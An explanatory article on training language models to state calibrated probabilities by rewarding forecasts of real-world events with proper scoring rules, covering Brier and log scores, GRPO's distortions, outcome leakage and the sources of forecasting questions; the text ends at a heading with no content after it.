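# Training AI confidence on questions that resolve only after the training run

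## What does it mean to train confidence on questions that resolve later?

A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can attach a probability to what it writes, such as a 70% chance that a bill will pass or 95% confidence in a date. Calibration is how closely these probabilities match how often the model turns out to be right. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) gave the example of 100 predictions, each with a confidence of 0.8, of which 80 should be correct. They found that neural networks had become more accurate over the previous decade but worse calibrated, with average confidence often well above accuracy.

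Several research groups now try to improve a language model's probabilities by having it forecast real events and rewarding each forecast once the outcome is recorded. A question, such as whether a bill will pass by 30 June, resolves when its outcome is settled and recorded under criteria stated in advance. Other groups train confidence on quiz and mathematics questions whose answers have been in a dataset for years. A model cannot have memorised an event that has not happened yet, which makes forecasting attractive, but a training run cannot use the outcome until it exists.

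### Scoring a batch of forecasts

Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, not of any single one. Even under perfect calibration, about 30% of the events given a probability of 70% fail to happen (*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, 2026). Suppose a forecaster answers twenty yes-or-no questions, giving "yes" a probability of 90% on ten of them and 30% on the other ten.

| Stated probability | Questions | Came true | Observed frequency | Gap | Mean Brier score | Mean log score |
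|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 7 | 70% | 0.20 | 0.25 | −0.765 |
| 30% | 10 | 3 | 30% | 0 | 0.21 | −0.611 |
| All | 20 | 10 | 50% | 0.10 (average) | 0.23 | −0.688 |

The forecaster was overconfident at 90% and perfectly calibrated at 30%. Expected calibration error (ECE) combines these gaps into one number. To compute it, a researcher groups forecasts of similar probability into bins and finds the absolute difference between the average forecast and the observed frequency in each bin. The ECE is the average of these differences, weighted by each bin's share of the forecasts. Here it is ½ × 0.20 + ½ × 0 = 0.10.

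The Brier score of a single forecast is the squared difference (p − x)² between the stated probability p and the outcome x, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, so higher is better. A 90% forecast scores −0.105 if the event happens and −2.303 if it does not. Someone who says 50% to everything gets a Brier score of 0.25 and a log score of −0.693, whatever happens. The two scores differ most at extreme probabilities. If an event forecast at 99.9% does not happen, the Brier score is almost 1, the worst possible, while the log score is about −6.9 and has no lower limit.

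The always-50% forecaster is a useful baseline for published results. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) tested the open model Qwen3-32B on 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Before any forecasting training, the model had a Brier score of 0.247 and a log score of −0.721. A constant 50% would have nearly matched its Brier score and beaten its log score. After training on resolved events, its Brier score improved to 0.179 and its log score to −0.574, and its ECE fell from 0.218 to 0.104.

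For questions with several options, many papers compute the Brier score by adding up the squared gaps between forecast and outcome over all the options. The scale then runs to 2, and the score for a yes-or-no question is twice the usual figure, as *RCProb* (2026), a paper on extracting rules from classification trees, notes. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.731 for an untrained model on one benchmark of this sort, slightly better than the 0.771 from spreading the probability evenly over the options.

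### Why the true probability scores best

Glenn Brier proposed his score in 1950. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025), he was the first to look for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". Such a rule is called a proper scoring rule. Under it, a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it believes. If no other report does equally well, the rule is strictly proper.

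For the Brier score the proof takes a few lines, and Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, give it in this form. Let the event have true probability q, and let the forecaster report p. With probability q the event happens and the loss is (1 − p)². With probability 1 − q it does not, and the loss is p². So:

expected loss = q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²
= p² − 2pq + q
= (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

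The second term does not contain p, so the forecaster's report cannot change it. The first term is zero when p = q and positive otherwise, so exaggerating or hedging towards 50% increases the average penalty. For an event with a 70% chance, the average penalty is 0.21 for a report of 70%, 0.25 for 90% and 0.30 for 100%.

The log score is also strictly proper. Its expected value is q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p), and setting the slope to zero again gives p = q. Both rules therefore favor the ideal forecaster, but Waghmare and Ziegel stress that different proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data. If the forecaster in the table above had said 95% instead of 90%, the average Brier score would have been 0.241, still better than that of the constant 50% forecast, but the average log score would have dropped to −0.773, well below that of the constant forecast.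 A developer's choice of training score therefore affects how harshly a model is penalized for near-certainty that turns out wrong.

### What a Brier score is made of

The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the average Brier score splits into three parts. Group the forecasts by stated probability, as in the table. Then:

Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − discrimination

Uncertainty is b(1 − b), where b is the share of all the events that happened. It depends on the questions alone, and no forecaster can reduce it. Calibration error is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and its observed frequency. Discrimination is the average squared gap between each group's observed frequency and b, and it measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that do not. (The split is exact when all forecasts in a group are identical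 and approximate when they are merely close.)

For the twenty questions, uncertainty is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and calibration error is ½ × 0.20² = 0.02. Each group's outcome rate was 0.20 away from the overall rate of one half, so discrimination is 0.20² = 0.04, and 0.25 + 0.02 − 0.04 gives the 0.23 in the table. The always-50% forecaster has an ECE of zero on these questions, but it also has no discrimination. *RCProb* warns that uninformative probabilities like this can have a small calibration error, which is why a proper score should accompany any ECE.

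A model's Brier score can improve through better discrimination while its calibration stays the same or gets worse. In Turtel and colleagues' baseline, taking the median of seven forecasts from the untrained Qwen3-32B slightly improved its Brier score on the Metaculus questions, from 0.247 to 0.239, but worsened its ECE from 0.218 to 0.229. Ye and colleagues make a related distinction for models that search for their own evidence. The information gap is what the model failed to find, and the reporting gap is the difference between the probability its evidence supports and the one it states. Only the reporting gap concerns honesty, but a proper score rewards closing either.

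### From score to reward

In reinforcement learning, a model produces several outputs for the same prompt, and a program gives each one a number called the reward. An update to the model's weights then makes the higher-scoring outputs more likely. Much recent progress in mathematics and programming has come from training on tasks where a program can check the final answer, giving a reward of 1 if it matches the known answer and 0 otherwise.

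A right-or-wrong reward does not depend on the model's stated confidence. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, the model earns 0.7 on average for giving it, whether it states 51% confidence or 100%. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add that a wrong answer earns no less than declining to answer, so the model maximizes its reward by always guessing. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) likewise argues from scoring theory that right-or-wrong rewards target accuracy, are not a proper score, and should be expected to produce overconfidence.

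The remedy is to include a proper scoring rule in the reward. Damani and colleagues keep the point for a correct answer and subtract a Brier penalty on the stated confidence. Turtel and colleagues use the log score of the forecast as the entire reward. Both rewards need a label recording what was true, and the two approaches differ in the labels they use.

### Two kinds of label

A researcher-fixed answer is one that the makers of a dataset knew and wrote down before training. In one experiment, Damani and colleagues trained a model on 20,000 examples from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and counted an answer as correct if it matched the stored text exactly. Any uncertainty about whether an answer is correct is the model's own. They note in a footnote that once the model has produced an answer, the objective probability that it is correct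 is either 0 or 1. A predictor with limited information or computing time can still reasonably be unsure which.

An outcome label records something that nobody knew when the model made its forecast. In *Evolving with Open Worlds*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026) have a program read 125 news websites each day and write questions about the following day, and they contrast the outcomes with "a fixed answer key". A resolver, which may be a person, a program or another model, must then find out what happened. Turtel and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash, which saw later news but never the forecasts. They distinguish this from the common practice of using a language model to judge answers, in which the judge rereads the same material the first model had and may share its blind spots. Their resolver has new evidence but can misread it, so outcome labels can still be wrong.

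Whether an outcome is new to a model depends on the model's knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training text is supposed to contain nothing. Anthropic's specifications page *Claude Fable 5* gives a cutoff of January 2026 for a model released on 9 June 2026. OpenAI's page for another model, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 30 April 2026. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, caution that companies publish these dates to tell users when answers become unreliable, and that the training text may include somewhat later events. A model's release date is a firm limit on what that text can cover, provided the weights do not change afterwards. Ye and colleagues used this stricter test. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, which became public on 28 July 2025, on forecasts that start on 1 August. Outcomes can still reach a model in other ways, especially through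 a search engine.

### One question, three timings

A question that resolves after a training run has ended cannot be used in that run, because the reward cannot be computed without the answer. "Training on the future" therefore refers to three different practices. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example question that can illustrate all three: will the highest temperature in Dallas on 18 April be between 84 and 85°F? We assume the year is 2026.

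Live training stores each forecast until its question resolves. In the system that Han and colleagues built, the model receives its questions at 20:00, in this example on 17 April. It must search the web at least once, and it works through each question four times. Suppose these four rollouts (single sampled runs) produce forecasts of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. At 20:30 the next evening, a program looks up the outcome. If the high was 81°F, the event did not happen, and the rewards, which are negated Brier scores, are −0.01, −0.04, −0.09 and −0.16. The update then favours the reasoning that led to 10%. If the high had been 84°F, the update would have favoured the reasoning that led to 40%. A single outcome doesn't reveal the true chance of the event, so the training has to average over many questions.

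Offline training uses the same question after its answer is known. If a laboratory starts a run in November 2026 with a model that has a January cutoff, like Claude Fable 5's, the Dallas temperature has already been on record for seven months. The researchers give the model only material dated up to 17 April, collect its forecasts and score them within seconds. Turtel and colleagues trained this way on forecasts dated from July 2024 to January 2025. Nobody knew the outcomes on the forecast dates, but by the time of training anyone except the model could know them, and the method depends on keeping them from the model. The Dallas question would be unusable for a model with GPT-6 Astra's cutoff of 30 April, because a weather table in its training text may contain the answer.

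A developer can also put the question to a model after its training has ended and score the forecast later. Foresight Arena, a public contest that Nechepurenko and Shuvalov describe, enforces this order for questions from a prediction market. Each entrant files a coded fingerprint of its forecasts before a deadline and reveals the forecasts afterwards, and a program scores them once the market resolves. A forecast of 20% for Dallas would earn a Brier score of 0.04 if the temperature fell outside the range, but the score would not change the model. Its developer might then add the question and its outcome to a successor's training data. That would be offline training again, and it would work only if the successor's other training text stopped before 18 April.

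Paleka and colleagues say the gold standard for judging a forecaster is to ask it questions, wait for them to resolve, and score its answers. This can take months or years, so researchers usually run a backtest, in which they ask a model to forecast as if it were some past date, about events whose outcomes they already know. A backtest has the same set-up as offline training, except that researchers report the score instead of using it to update the model's weights.

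Proper scores guarantee only that a model's best report is the probability of the recorded answer, given the information it has, wherever that answer comes from. If the model remembers the answer, that probability is close to 1, and the reward teaches recall. If the answer key or the resolver is wrong, the best report moves away from the truth. Fixed answers are plentiful and available immediately, but the model may memorise them. Outcomes are new to the model, but using them requires either waiting for events to resolve or hiding past outcomes well enough. Which kind of label better teaches honest confidence, and what are its drawbacks?

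## How is a model trained on outcomes it could not have known?

Most published experiments use offline training, on past events whose outcomes the researchers withhold until the model has committed to a probability.

### One training step

*Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) includes a sample question about whether SpaceX's Starship rocket would lift off before 1 May 2023. For example, a model whose training text ends in 2022 could be given this question with a forecast date of 18 April 2023. A program would assemble a prompt from the question, its resolution criteria, the date and the latest news. By 18 April, SpaceX had its launch licence, a frozen valve had stopped an attempt the day before, and Elon Musk had written that the company would try again in a few days.

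The model works through this prompt several times. It picks its words partly at random, so it weighs the evidence differently across rollouts and reaches different probabilities. Suppose four rollouts give 90%, 80%, 60% and 10%. Starship left the pad on 20 April, so the outcome is 1. A program rewards each forecast with its negated Brier score, then subtracts the group's average reward, here −0.255, from each reward to get that rollout's advantage.

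| Forecast | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | −0.01 | +0.245 |
| 80% | −0.04 | +0.215 |
| 60% | −0.16 | +0.095 |
| 10% | −0.81 | −0.555 |

Finally, the program adjusts the model's weights so that the words of a rollout become slightly more likely if its advantage is positive and slightly less likely if it is negative. The further the advantage is from zero, the bigger the change. In this group, the update mainly discourages the reasoning that ended in 10%. The model never reads the outcome, which affects it only through the change in its weights. A real run uses dozens of questions in each update and makes a hundred or more updates.

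This comparison within a group is the core of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek developed for training on mathematics. It is useful for forecasting because outcomes are noisy. If a launch that everyone expected fails, all four rollouts score badly. Subtracting their average score removes the shared part of the penalty and leaves the difference between better and worse forecasts made from the same information.

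### Selecting and ranking forecasts

Earlier methods used outcomes to choose examples for the model to imitate. Halawi and colleagues took questions from five forecasting sites and had GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 produce 16 candidate forecasts per question. They kept a candidate only if its Brier score was better than that of the combined forecast of the site's human users, then trained GPT-4 on the reasoning behind the forecasts they kept.

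Selecting forecasts this way favours bold ones. If the crowd says 60% and the event happens, a forecast of 99% beats the crowd just as one of 65% does. To limit overconfidence, Halawi and colleagues discarded forecasts more than 15 percentage points from the crowd's and averaged each remaining forecast with the crowd's. Much of the probability that the model learned to state therefore came from human forecasters, while the outcome helped determine which forecasts it was trained on.

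The team kept 13,253 of 73,632 candidates. The finished system, which also retrieved news and combined six forecasts, had a Brier score of 0.179 on later questions, against 0.149 for the crowd. Removing the fine-tuned model raised the score to 0.186, and removing the news as well raised it to 0.206, so the news contributed almost three times as much as the fine-tuning. The training questions had also resolved before June 2023, which the team treated as the models' cutoff, so some of the outcomes may already have been in the models' training data.

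In *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger (2025) trained models on events after the models' knowledge cutoff, without using crowd forecasts. They took 9,800 training questions from Polymarket, a market where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. They used two models with 14 billion parameters each, Phi-4 and a small version of DeepSeek-R1. Each model forecast every question until it had produced two different probabilities. The forecast closer to the outcome was ranked higher, so 4% ranked above 8% if the event did not happen. They then trained each model on these ranked pairs with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which teaches a model to favour the better output of a pair.

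On 2,300 later questions, DeepSeek's Brier score improved from 0.212 to 0.197 and Phi-4's from 0.221 to 0.200, close to the 0.196 of OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. A control run supports the claim that the improvement came from training on the outcomes. When the team ranked the pairs at random, DeepSeek stayed at 0.212 and Phi-4 improved only to 0.214.

However, ranking forecasts discards the size of their errors. The forecast closer to the outcome is preferred, and the preference is as strong for a pair of 4% and 8% as for a pair of 5% and 95%. The results are consistent with the model becoming bolder. The share of DeepSeek's forecasts with a Brier score below 0.05 (within about 22 points of the outcome) rose from 23% to 33%, while the share above 0.5 (more than 70 points off) rose from 7.5% to 8.5%. The average score improved, but the paper reports no calibration error, so it does not show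 whether the added confidence was justified.

### Scoring every forecast

Three months later, most of the same team replaced the ranking with a reward. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained the same small DeepSeek model on 10,000 Polymarket questions. For each question, they picked a random forecast date between its opening and scheduled close and put news headlines from before that date in the prompt. The reward was the negated Brier score, and an answer with no readable probability received −1, the worst possible value. In a second set of runs, they added 100,000 questions generated by a language model.

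The team compared DPO with three ways of turning rewards into updates. A modified GRPO only subtracts the group average, as in the Starship example. Standard GRPO adds a further step, described below. The team's version of ReMax subtracts a learned estimate of the reward instead of the group average.

The test set was 1,265 Polymarket questions whose forecast dates all fell after the last training question had resolved. The two trained models in this table learned from all 110,000 training questions, and the ReMax row combines seven forecasts per question.

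| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 14B before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| ReMax, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Modified GRPO | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

A model that fits on a single server beat o1, a leading reasoning model of the time, in calibration and, by a smaller margin, in Brier score. The Brier lead over o1 was statistically significant for ReMax (0.011) but not for modified GRPO (0.010). Most of the gain was possible without the extra questions or the combining. The best model trained on the 10,000 market questions alone, also with ReMax, reached a Brier score of 0.199 and an ECE of 0.067. The market still had a much better Brier score than the models. It was only slightly better calibrated, so most of its advantage must have come from discrimination.

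The trained models still had some information that the market lacked. In a simulation where each model bet one share on every question, ReMax made $52 on $433 of stakes and o1 made $39. Almost all of ReMax's profit came from questions that the market priced between 40% and 60%.

Standard GRPO without safeguards produced too many extreme forecasts, which is a problem for calibration. Of the resulting model's forecasts, 39.3% were below 10% or above 90%, many of them at exactly 0 or 1. Its forecast that Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event was 0.000, and its written reasoning called the chance "extremely low, almost zero". With modified GRPO, only 7.9% of forecasts were in those ranges, but some answers switched between English and Chinese or broke into fragments. The team then added penalties for gibberish, foreign-language passages and missing explanations.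 In the run on the larger dataset, which used these penalties, 13.1% of forecasts were in the extreme ranges and garbled text was rarer.

### Why standard GRPO pushes forecasts to extremes

Standard GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group, which keeps updates at a similar size across questions. This may do little harm when the reward is simply right or wrong, but it is more harmful with a proper scoring rule, because the size of an error is what teaches calibration.

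If an event happened, forecasts of 90% and 80% score −0.01 and −0.04, which are 0.015 above and below their average. Forecasts of 80% and 10% score −0.04 and −0.81, which are 0.385 above and below theirs. The second pair should produce an update about 26 times as strong. Dividing these differences by each pair's standard deviation gives +1 and −1 for both pairs, so the large error no longer counts for more than the small one.

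Over many questions, this lost information becomes overconfidence. Suppose an event has true probability q and two rollouts report a and b, where b is the higher. Averaging over both possible outcomes, the advantage of the higher forecast is:

without the division: ½ (b − a)(2q − a − b)

with the division: q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1

The first expression is positive only when q is above the midpoint of the two forecasts, so training favours whichever forecast is closer to q. The second is positive whenever the event is more likely than not, however high the forecasts are. For an event with a 70% chance and forecasts of 70% and 90%, the average advantage of the 90% forecast is −0.02 without the division and +0.4 with it. Staying at 70% would give the model the best expected score, but the updates with the division push it towards 100%.

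Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, isolated the fault by training a minimal model on 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories, each with a set true probability. The reward was the log score. Under standard GRPO, the model learned to give the lowest available probability to every category below 50% and the highest to every category above it. Its ECE was 0.239, compared with 0.002 for the same method without the division. They found the same problem in a language model, Qwen3-4B, which they trained to predict whether disabling a gene would strongly affect a cell. Its ECE was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it. Accuracy, counting any forecast above 50% as a "yes", was almost the same in both versions, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

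With more than two rollouts, the effect depends on how much the rewards vary under each outcome. Ye and colleagues proved that in large groups, standard GRPO behaves as if it had divided each outcome's probability by the standard deviation of the rewards under that outcome, then rescaled the results to add up to one. If forecasts cluster tightly around the correct 70%, their Brier rewards vary less when the event happens than when it does not, so the update pushes them towards about 84%. Once the forecasts reach 84%, the target rises to about 92%, and it keeps rising as they move closer to certainty.

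For questions with several possible answers, Ye and colleagues showed that the distortion can also flatten the probabilities or shift them from one answer to another. They trained GLM-4.5-Air with and without the division, under both the Brier and the log score, and found that dividing made forecasts too extreme. It also made both scores progressively worse but left the accuracy of the top answer roughly unchanged. The Brier score worsened mainly because calibration did, according to Murphy's decomposition of the score.

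Leaving out the division fixes the problem, and most later forecasting experiments have done so. A proper scoring rule alone therefore doesn't ensure honest forecasts, because the update method can undo the incentive the score creates.

### Results with larger models

The largest reported drop in expected calibration error (ECE) comes from *Future-as-Label* (January 2026), in which training more than halved Qwen3-32B's ECE on human-written Metaculus questions, to 0.104. Qwen3-235B, a model seven times the size, had an ECE of 0.191 on the same questions without this training. Turtel and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B for one pass through 5,120 questions generated from news, with four rollouts per question and 160 updates on batches of 32 questions. On another 500 questions from the same generator, ECE fell from 0.173 to 0.060, and the Brier score improved from 0.243 to 0.198.

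The untrained 32B model did hardly better than a constant forecast of 50%, so much of what it learned in training may have been how often such questions resolve "yes". But the gain also held on the Metaculus test, so it was not limited to the style of the generated questions. The team has released the training data and the model, so others can check the result.

Mantic, a company that builds automated forecasters, started from a stronger system. It described its experiment in *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a March 2026 guest post for Thinking Machines. Mantic took about 10,000 questions of the form "Will this event occur before this date?" and had research agents collect background on each one in advance. The model, OpenAI's open gpt-oss-120b, read this background and described several scenarios for when the event might occur. A program converted these into a probability that the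 event would occur before the deadline. Training used eight rollouts per question and a Brier reward.

Mantic reports results on a Metaculus scale where always forecasting 50% scores 0 points and perfect foresight scores 100. Training raised gpt-oss-120b from 38.6 to 45.8 points, slightly above Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Always forecasting 18.8%, the share of "yes" outcomes in the previous tournament, would have scored 22.3. Without the prepared research and the scenario tools, training added 3 points instead of 7.

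The scale is a form of the log score, so the rise could reflect better calibration, better discrimination or both. The post gives no separate calibration figure. The test tournament ran in the second quarter of 2025, but the training questions extend to December 2025, so research for a later training question could include the answer to a test question. The post does not discuss this overlap.

Several of these authors have a commercial interest in the results. *Future-as-Label* has four authors, all of whom work at Lightning Rod Labs, a company whose proprietary software generates forecasting questions and their answers. Two of the preference-training paper's three authors also work there, as do three of the five authors who reported the Polymarket experiment with ReMax. Mantic reported on its own forecasting system, on the site of the company whose training service it used. Halawi and colleagues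 worked at the University of California, Berkeley, and Bereket and Leskovec at Stanford.

### Which score makes the best reward?

Proper scoring rules share the same ideal forecast but can affect a model differently during training. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) compared five rules on gpt-oss-120b, keeping the data, the number of updates and the other settings the same. It used 7,076 questions for training and 965 for testing.

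Besides the log and Brier scores, they tried the spherical score and two scores from the beta family. The spherical score divides the probability given to what happened by √(p² + (1 − p)²), where p is the forecast probability. Beta(2,8) puts most weight on errors at low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) on errors near 50%. The last three columns of the table give estimates of how much each source contributed to a model's improvement, as a percentage of the untrained model's Brier score.

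| Reward | Brier score | ECE | Less bias | Less noise | More information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.186 | 0.110 | – | – | – |
| Log | 0.165 | 0.043 | 6.1 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 5.8 | 0.4 | 3.7 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 6.4 | −0.4 | 2.2 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.045 | 6.6 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.095 | 3.7 | −1.6 | 3.7 |

All five rewards improved the Brier score, but the Beta(8,8) reward barely improved calibration. Beta(8,8) is a proper score, but it changes very little when the forecast is far from 50%, so training on it does little to correct extreme forecasts.

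The small differences at the top of the table are less certain because the main comparison used one training run per reward. When the team repeated the log and Brier runs with three random seeds each, the Brier-trained model's tiny lead in Brier score reversed, with the Brier runs averaging 0.1662 and the log runs 0.1651. The log-trained models were still better calibrated on average, with an ECE of 0.043 against 0.066, although the worst log run (0.063) was no better than a typical Brier run.

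Mantic preferred the Brier score because training was more stable with it than with the log score. Mantic suggests this may be because Brier rewards have a limited range. Turtel and colleagues limited the log score's penalty by restricting probabilities to between 0.1% and 99.9%.

The last three columns of the table show how much of the estimated gain came from changes in bias, noise and information. Bias means that a model's probabilities are too high or too low on average. Noise is variation in the forecasts that is unrelated to the outcomes, and information is variation that tracks them. With every reward, the reduction in bias accounts for more than half of the estimated gain. To a large extent, the trained models had learned that most of the things people ask about do not happen. Only 27% of the training questions resolved "yes", and the trained models gave low probabilities far more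 often than the untrained one.

The improvement in calibration is real, but a developer might get much of it without reinforcement learning, by using past questions to fit a formula that lowers all of the model's probabilities. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* calls for comparing training with a proper score to such an external calibrator, with the same data, model and computing budget. Turtel and colleagues did not make this comparison. The Brier-trained model's gain in information is harder to explain this way, because a formula that shifts every forecast in the same direction cannot show which events are more likely than others. In the repeated runs, Brier training again added more information than log training but left more bias and noise.

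### When the model must also propose the answer

In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained models on questions such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister. The model has to give a name as well as its confidence, whereas a yes-or-no question needs only a probability. The researchers generated about 52,000 of these open-ended questions from news articles and compared three rewards on Qwen3-8B.

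The first reward gave one point for a correct answer. Accuracy rose, but the model's stated confidence became so unreliable that it would have scored better by stating zero confidence in every answer. The second reward, from Damani and colleagues, also subtracted a Brier penalty. This improved calibration, but the model answered "Unknown" with near-zero confidence on about 40% of the questions.

The arithmetic of the reward explains why. If the model's best guess has probability c of being right and the model reports c honestly, its expected reward is:

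c[1 − (1 − c)²] − (1 − c)c² = c²

A guess with a 10% chance of being right gets an average reward of 0.01, barely more than the zero for answering "Unknown". The reward therefore does little to encourage the model to look for a plausible name on a hard question, and if it never guesses, it cannot learn which guesses succeed.

The third reward gave a second point for a correct answer. The expected reward for an honest guess is then c + c², or 0.11 for the same 10% guess. The second point does not depend on the stated confidence, so the best confidence to report is still c. The share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%. On the 207 validation questions, accuracy was higher than with the Damani reward, and the Brier score was as good by the end of training. Chandak and colleagues used this reward for their final model, OpenForecaster.

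The form of the question also affected what the model learned. In a separate comparison, training on 20,000 yes-or-no questions produced almost no improvement on open-ended ones, and training on 20,000 open-ended questions did not help on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. Training on a mixture helped on both. Putting a probability on a given event and thinking of likely events appear to be partly separate skills.

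### Searching during training

In the experiments so far, the model reads material that someone else has collected, so it cannot learn to look for missing information, and its forecasts are limited by what the prompt contains. Ye and colleagues instead let GLM-4.5-Air search a dated news archive, read articles and run calculations before each forecast. They also had it forecast each of 1,028 Polymarket events on several dates before the event resolved, so that they could use each outcome to score about four forecasts made with different information.

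On the main test, the Brier score fell from 0.731 to 0.626, on a scale from 0 to 2. A model trained on the same events with only one date per event reached 0.668. The advantage of using several dates was largest more than two weeks before resolution (0.072) and smallest in the last three days (0.017).

To find out what had improved, the team saved the articles that the trained and untrained models had found and gave them to various models to read. The trained model's articles improved every reader's Brier score, but only by 0.011 to 0.016. The trained model scored about 0.06 better than the untrained one when both read the same articles, and 0.035 better when neither had any. So more than half of the 0.06 advantage was present before the model read anything, which fits the large role of bias in the scoring-rule comparison.

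A smaller experiment shows that a model can become better calibrated and still forecast poorly. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-35B on 2,113 Polymarket questions, using live web search with later information filtered out. Its expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.185 to 0.128, and the share of questions it answered rose from 79% to nearly all. Its Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.254, the best of the models tested, with Claude Opus 4.5 next at 0.256. But answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25, better than any of these scores. The questions were hard, since the team had excluded those where the market was already below 10% or above 90%, but models did better when they could see the market price, scoring between 0.186 and 0.215.

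Another approach rewards the forecaster's research instead of the outcome. In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026), a judge model, GLM-5.2, grades each stage of the research against a rubric. Training ended by 25 August 2026, before the questions had resolved, so neither the forecaster nor the judge could find the answers online. This prevents leakage, and the reward also avoids the noise of single outcomes. However, the reward depends on how one model grades reasoning, and it does not measure calibration.

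### Does each question have to come once, and in date order?

In their Polymarket experiment with ReMax, Turtel and colleagues showed the model each question once, in chronological order. They report that repeated passes lead to severe overfitting, because the model "learns the future" once it has received rewards based on the outcomes. Order could also matter because news attached to a June question may mention how a May question turned out. In date order, the model has finished with the May question before it sees that news, but in a shuffled run it may have picked up the answer first, and the reward then reinforces recall.

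Chandak and colleagues found no notable difference between training in date order and in random order, and they trained OpenForecaster for five passes over the data. The model still improved on questions that resolved in the months after its training data ended, which would be surprising if it had mainly memorised outcomes. Even Turtel's group had earlier seen gains up to the fourth or fifth pass with preference training.

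Neither paper reports the scores behind its position, and the two experiments differ too much to settle the question. The Polymarket set was a fifth the size of Chandak and colleagues' set, and market questions often come in clusters about the same event, so a model that learned one outcome could infer several others. Ye and colleagues' results suggest that reusing an outcome is not harmful in itself. Their model did better when each outcome was used to score several forecasts, but it was given different news each time.

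## Where do the questions and their outcomes come from?

Each training run described so far used about 1,000 to 110,000 resolved questions. Researchers first took such questions from forecasting sites, where people had been writing them for years. Many now have language models write them from the news, which is faster but changes what the questions are like.

### Questions written for human forecasters

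In *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks*, Zou, Xiao and colleagues (2022) built Autocast, a dataset of 6,707 questions, by collecting every available question from three public tournaments: Metaculus, Good Judgment Open and CSET Foretell. They wanted experienced question writers because an earlier dataset had relied on crowdworkers, one of whom wrote an unclear question about how many people "the Representative of an internet" would speak to by September 2019.

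About half of the Autocast questions had not resolved, and some concerned events decades away. Zou and colleagues suggested training on the unresolved questions with the human crowd's forecast as the target, but a model trained that way learns to imitate people's opinions and gets no signal from outcomes. *AutoCast++* (2023), a follow-up that improved the search for relevant news, lists 3,187 true-or-false questions for training and 775 for testing.

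Zou and colleagues also balanced the true-or-false questions by rewriting some as their negations. Real tournament questions are not balanced. About 30% of Metaculus yes-or-no questions resolve "yes", according to *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026). Always forecasting 30% on such questions would give a Brier score of 0.21, against 0.25 for always forecasting 50%. On a balanced set, 50% is the best constant answer, and a model that learns to default to it will start too high on real questions.

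Halawi and colleagues gathered a much larger collection, covering 2015 to 2024, and discarded most of it. (INFER is the successor to CSET Foretell, and Manifold is a site where users bet play money on questions that anyone can post.)

| Site | Questions collected | Yes-or-no questions kept |
|---|---|---|
| Manifold | 24,284 | 1,725 |
| Polymarket | 12,689 | 599 |
| Metaculus | 8,881 | 2,081 |
| Good Judgment Open | 2,592 | 1,005 |
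| INFER | 308 | 106 |
| All | 48,754 | 5,516 |

They removed vague and personal questions, such as "Will I finish my homework tonight?", and questions on Manifold and Polymarket with few forecasts or little trading. They also dropped questions that opened before their models' cutoff and closed after it. The remaining questions were scheduled to stay open for about 70 days on average and took about 42 days to resolve.

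Paleka and colleagues found that in the second half of 2024, more than half of the questions that resolved on Manifold each month had fewer than 12 forecasters. Many of these were good questions that a popularity filter could exclude, and such a filter is especially likely to exclude questions that resolve quickly.

Each site's questions also reflect its users' interests. Polymarket has many questions on cryptocurrency prices and sport, Metaculus on technology, and Manifold on users' own lives, while US politics is over-represented on all of them. The mix changes over time. Questions that Zou and colleagues classed as "social" rose from 12.6% of Autocast's training set to 28.2% of its later test set, possibly because of Covid-19. A model that is well calibrated on one year's questions can therefore face a different mix the next year.

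### What ForecastBench contains

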